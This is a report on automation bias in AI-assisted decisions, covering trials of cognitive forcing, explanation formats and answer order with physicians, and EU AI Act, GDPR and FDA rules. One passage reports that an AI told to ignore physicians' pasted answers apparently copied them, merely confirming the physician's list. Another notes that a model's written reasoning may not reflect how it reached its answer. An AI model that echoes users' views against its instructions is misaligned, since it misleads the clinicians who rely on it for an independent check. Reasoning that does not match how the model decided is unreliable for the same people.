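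Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. The table combines these three forms of cognitive forcing.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient when it erred | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI erred | 49% | 8% | 27% |
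| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think before accepting the AI's advice (cognitive forcing) reduced over-reliance considerably, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Cognitive forcing didn't improve overall accuracy, so people must have done worse with it when the AI was right. Judging by the overall figures, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that cognitive forcing made people rely less on the AI's correct predictions.

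Cognitive forcing therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI errs in more than about one case in five. With an AI that errs in one case in 20, it would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. This is a rough estimate from one simple task, and a hospital might accept the loss if the errors that forcing prevents are more dangerous than those it causes. But the estimate suggests that forcing becomes less useful as AI systems improve, unless the system can limit it to doubtful cases.

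Not all later tests have found a benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias, most clearly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the remedy most. Perhaps a forced pause helps only if people can use it to work out the answer. Most people can judge the carbohydrates in a meal, but a patient's risk of violence may remain unclear however long they think.

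Users also dislike the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, notes that the steps that reduce over-reliance most are often frustrating or cumbersome to users. At work, people may try to bypass these steps, for example by typing a random first answer to reach the AI's advice.

### Should the physician or the AI answer first?

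*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgment. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an explanation.

Deferring more to an AI does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 physicians in the United States diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could then revise. The AI also compared its reasoning with the physicians' and commented on the differences.

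| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis did not differ significantly in overall score from those who saw it first, but they scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% interval 1.1 to 16). The AI was better than most of the physicians, so those who kept more of their own answers probably lost more than they gained. After the physicians who answered first saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

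The trial had no planted errors, so it doesn't show which order protects better against wrong advice. It was also small, and six physicians in the answer-first group did not always follow the procedure.

Everett and colleagues also found an unexpected problem with having physicians answer first. The physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI seems to have copied them, although it had instructions to ignore them when analysing the case. In a sample of 29 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where the AI answered first, the figure was 3%.

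Showing the AI a physician's answer before it does its own analysis could undo the benefit of a second opinion. Suppose a physician considers only appendicitis, kidney stones and a urinary infection, and enters these into the AI. If it returns the same three with a few confident comments, she will feel that it has confirmed her list, even though it has only repeated it. A safer design would record her answer but hide it from the AI until the AI has finished its own analysis.

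Early advice may also be more useful because the physician has not yet settled on a theory. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming their first hypotheses, but barely helped afterwards. Asking physicians for their own answer first therefore protects them from bad advice partly by making all advice less influential.

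### When explanations help

An explanation can help users catch a wrong suggestion if it makes the suggestion easier to check. For example, if an AI extracts an emissions figure from a long company report and highlights the table cell it came from, the user can quickly see whether the cell is for the right year. If the AI instead explains that the figure "reflects the company's reported emissions", the user still has to search the report, and the explanation only makes the answer sound better supported.

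*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* suggests that people check advice if checking seems worth the effort. Five studies with 731 participants support this view. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance in these studies only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. *AI Watchdog* also cites other work in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The two effects may cancel out on average. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes that the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

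Language models can explain a diagnosis in many ways, and Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format matters. They gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 real cases each, with images and a short description, which produced 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood with a short justification for each
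- a step-by-step explanation of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis

The researchers left all of GPT-4's advice unedited, including its errors. The ranges in the table show how the results varied depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong. For the list, "followed" means that the radiologist chose the first condition listed.

| Format | AI right, out of 20 cases | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
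|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 | +5.0 points | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five | 13 (first on the list) or 16 (anywhere) | +2.5 points | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step by step | 16 | +12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

Only the step-by-step format produced significantly better results than working without AI, and it also did significantly better than the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists recognise the AI's errors.

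The table supports only part of that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the step-by-step explanation as with a single diagnosis, so the explanation did not visibly help them reject errors. It did better than the single diagnosis because radiologists followed correct advice somewhat more often, and because GPT-4 was right in one more case when it reasoned step by step.

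That second reason complicates every comparison between the formats, because the groups received advice of different quality. When the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was right, the step-by-step group still did best. In a separate analysis of only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists were correct 94% of the time with the step-by-step explanation, 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis, compared with 78% without AI. The list had no disadvantage in these cases, although the high scores suggest that the AI was right in nearly all of them.

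The result most relevant to missing options is that the list did poorly when GPT-4's advice was wrong. In four of the seven cases where GPT-4 put the wrong condition first, the right one was missing from the list. One of these four was a woman with uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the eye. GPT-4's list gave metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, sarcoma and two inflammatory diseases, each with a reasonable comment, but left out melanoma, which the step-by-step version named.

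Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. They cite earlier research on how people judge whether a branching diagram of possibilities is complete. The idea fits Harada's finding that physicians took more of their diagnoses from an incomplete list. But radiologists who chose the first condition listed may have trusted the AI's ranking. Each format also produced only four to seven wrong answers, and not always in the same cases, so the list's errors may have been more tempting than those in the other formats. A fairer test would present the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

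GPT-4 is now an old model, and Spitzer and colleagues expect lists to be more useful with more accurate AI. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. If it doesn't, a radiologist can still use the explanation to check the diagnosis against the image, but even a flawless explanation is not evidence that the model reasoned well.

### Remedies for missing options

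Most of these remedies draw attention to what the AI suggested. A physician who has read a warning may test more carefully for appendicitis, a kidney stone and an infection but still not think of ovarian torsion. A traffic light that rates only the stated recommendation has a similar limitation, because every condition on an incomplete list can be plausible. A more specific warning, such as "the right diagnosis may not be on this list", might help more, but none of these trials tested one.

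Answering before reading the list is more promising, but the only evidence is a comparison of experienced physicians with interns in Harada's trial, where participants chose when to read it. A direct trial would give all physicians the same incomplete list, randomly assign half of them to write down their own diagnoses first, and count how many in each group name the missing diagnosis. It should also include complete lists, to measure how much good advice those who answer first fail to use.

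Showing more options made people rely less on an extreme AI analysis, but it did not clearly help with sepsis treatment or with finding flaws in sales analyses. *AI Watchdog* cites another approach, in which the AI divides a data analysis into smaller goals and lists its assumptions, such as "all the children live in the state", for the user to edit. This made the results easier to check and steer.

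The table shows what the trials found for each problem. "No trial" means that none of these studies tested the remedy against that problem.

| Remedy | Wrong suggestion | Missing option |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about the two errors | Wrong directives followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of 6 | No effect on unannounced events; no trial with incomplete lists |
| Order or prompt to verify | No clear effect | No effect on unannounced events; no trial with incomplete lists |
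| Second crew member | No clear effect | No effect on unannounced events; no trial with incomplete lists |
| Experiencing a failure | Errors fell from 20.4% to 4.5% | No trial |
| Warning about AI errors | Fewer errors in two of three experiments | No trial |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Scores rose by 7.6 points over right and wrong advice combined | No trial |
| Answering first, delay or advice on request | Over-reliance fell from 64% to 48% in one experiment; no effect in another | No trial |
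| Step-by-step explanation | No better than a single diagnosis at preventing errors | No trial |
| Several options or analyses | No clear benefit for sepsis treatment | Less reliance on an extreme analysis; mixed results for finding flaws |

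## Laws that require people to guard against over-reliance

The European Union's AI Act relies largely on making people aware of automation bias, an approach that has had mixed results in trials. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, and the legislative record barely explains why.

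### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between the company that puts an AI system on the market (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant is a deployer.

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must also supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

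- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not require a particular warning, training course or interface. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to implement.

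The Act describes automation bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's "output". This clearly covers a physician who accepts a system's wrong diagnosis. It fits less well when a physician overlooks ovarian torsion because the assistant's list omits it, since her mistake is assuming the list is complete. The duty to make the system's limitations clear may help her more, for example if the provider states how often its lists omit the right diagnosis.

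The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate, even though a false match can do serious harm in these settings.

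### Which systems it covers, and from when

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A system is also high-risk if it is used in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. An agent that helps analysts evaluate a farm advisory service would probably not be high-risk.

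These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New systems in sensitive areas (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| New systems in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
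| Systems already on the market | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

How the law treats an existing system depends on when the first unit of that model went on sale. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without complying with Article 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

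Until these dates, the closest duty in force is Article 4, which covers all AI systems. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a specific level.

### Whether anyone can enforce awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that an authority could prove that overseers were unaware of automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might argue that it only has to enable awareness, so a notice in the instructions is enough even if no one takes it in. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think automation bias among the overseers could itself be evidence that the provider failed to meet its duty.

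That evidence is hard to obtain, because a single wrong decision rarely shows bias. Re-running the decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. An expert could look at what the overseers had learned about automation bias, or check time stamps for signs of inattention. But time stamps are easy to misread, since a quick decision may only mean that the case was easy, as in the German breast-screening study.

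Sometimes it is also unclear which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who lets the result stand may have deferred to the tool, or may have reasonably judged that a difference of one candidate proves nothing. EU discrimination law would not settle the matter by applying the provider's threshold.

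This objection is weaker in medicine, where a biopsy often reveals the right answer. The objection about cost also seems weaker for a product that hundreds of hospitals use, since a provider could test it once with planted errors, and the Lahore trial needed only 44 physicians. Such a test would show whether the design tends to mislead people, but not whether a particular physician was biased on a particular day.

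Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where workload, training and fatigue affect it. A hospital can undo a well-designed warning by doubling a physician's caseload. They propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14. Because the Act requires overseers to have "necessary competence" and support, and specifically names automation bias, they argue that deployers should have to address it as far as they can. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

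A provider could also comply by making overseers doubt everything. Overseers would then reject good advice, harming the deployer and the people its decisions affect. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this could be justified because lawmakers may prefer some human error to letting machines take over decisions. But that preference could lead to worse decisions when the AI is accurate. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study already gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and more warnings might have led them to give it even less.

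One possible defence of the Act's loose wording is that the science is unsettled, and Laux and Ruschemeier accept that this may be the reason for it. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The standards are late, so there is still time to add such a reference.

Article 14 may not apply to some systems. A provider can decide that its system poses no significant risk even when used in a sensitive area, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The provider must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it, but nobody has to approve it before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system whatever its provider intended, and they suggest making providers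 consider automation bias in this assessment.

### When following a score counts as an automated decision

EU data-protection law addresses the problem by giving rights to the people affected by decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign every decision.

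The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

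The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. It is enough that the score in fact makes the person ineligible, according to National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023), and the refusal does not have to follow automatically. The Court then sent the case back to Germany for the lower court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

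The ruling does not depend on automation bias, since a loan officer who carefully considers an accurate score and follows it for good reasons also draws strongly on it. A policy of refusing everyone below a certain score would be much clearer evidence that a lender draws strongly on the scores than records of its decisions agreeing with them, which would not settle the question.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when the AI Act has been complied with. A bank could train its staff about automation bias and still be making automated decisions if the staff nearly always follow the credit score.

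The same reasoning might protect people whom an AI leaves out. If a recruiter reads only the ten applications that an AI shortlists, the AI has in practice rejected everyone else. The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit scores, so applying it to hiring is an extrapolation, but the recruiter seems to draw on the AI at least as strongly as the lender drew on SCHUFA.

Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene. This protects the person only to the extent that the human judges independently, and the Greek teachers only partly corrected the grades they reviewed.

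### How the FDA treats automation bias

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses automation bias to help determine which medical software it regulates. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and is not binding. It interprets a law that exempts software from regulation as a medical device if the software meets four criteria:

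1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads mammograms therefore remains a device, however well it explains itself.

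The FDA attributes both commission and omission errors to automation bias. In 2022, it linked the bias to showing a single answer instead of a list of options, according to Mondaq's *Developers Take Note FDA Issues Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*. The FDA's current passage on automation bias omits this link.

Software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive still fails the third criterion, which a list of options can meet. But the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

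The National Law Review notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This matters because software may offer a single option after wrongly treating the others as unlikely. An assistant that wrongly dismisses torsion, for example, would present its single diagnosis as confidently as if it were correct.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it did in validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing inputs. This could expose a diagnosis based on a test nobody performed, but it would not reveal that a diagnosis is missing from the software's list.

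Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because users are unlikely to have time for such a review. An assistant intended for emergencies like ovarian torsion would therefore still count as a device, but a similar one for routine appointments could be exempt.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises medical software companies, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and notes that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a paper from 2004. The second criticism is fair, but later research partly supports the FDA. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the countdown increased pathologists' reliance on the AI, though not the number of harmful switches.

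### How the requirements compare with the trials

The table sets the main requirements beside the closest evidence from the studies discussed so far.

| Requirement | Closest evidence | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: awareness of automation bias | Teaching and warnings reduced commission errors in some experiments | Effect on incomplete lists |
| AI Act: power to override | Skitka's students had it and followed two thirds of wrong directives | Comparison with people who lack it |
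| AI Act: two separate checks of a biometric match | A second crew member, busy with other work, made no clear difference | Separate checks of the same match |
| AI Act: competent, trained overseers | Experience often helped; physicians with 20 hours of training still followed wrong advice | Whether that training helped, since all of them had it |
| FDA: options instead of one directive | No clear benefit in sepsis decisions | Single answers limited to cases with one appropriate option |
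| FDA: reviewable basis | An accuracy figure and traffic light together raised scores; step-by-step reasoning did not prevent more errors | Plain-language descriptions of the algorithm and its data |
| FDA: no exemption for urgent decisions | A countdown increased reliance | Real emergencies |

The power to override is necessary, but it is weak protection against automation bias, since participants in nearly all of these experiments had it. A stop button helps when a system acts by itself, but it doesn't help a physician who has no reason to think anything is wrong.

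The case for the two-person rule is stronger than Skitka's result suggests, because each person must verify the match separately. The rule could still fail if both people see the AI's match first and neither knows how often such matches are wrong. A trial could give true and false matches to pairs of officers and to officers working alone, then compare the results.

Before selling a system, providers could run similar tests that include wrong suggestions and lists without the right option. Article 14 does not specifically require this. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to show that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation. A system could pass such a test even if its users never noticed a missing diagnosis.
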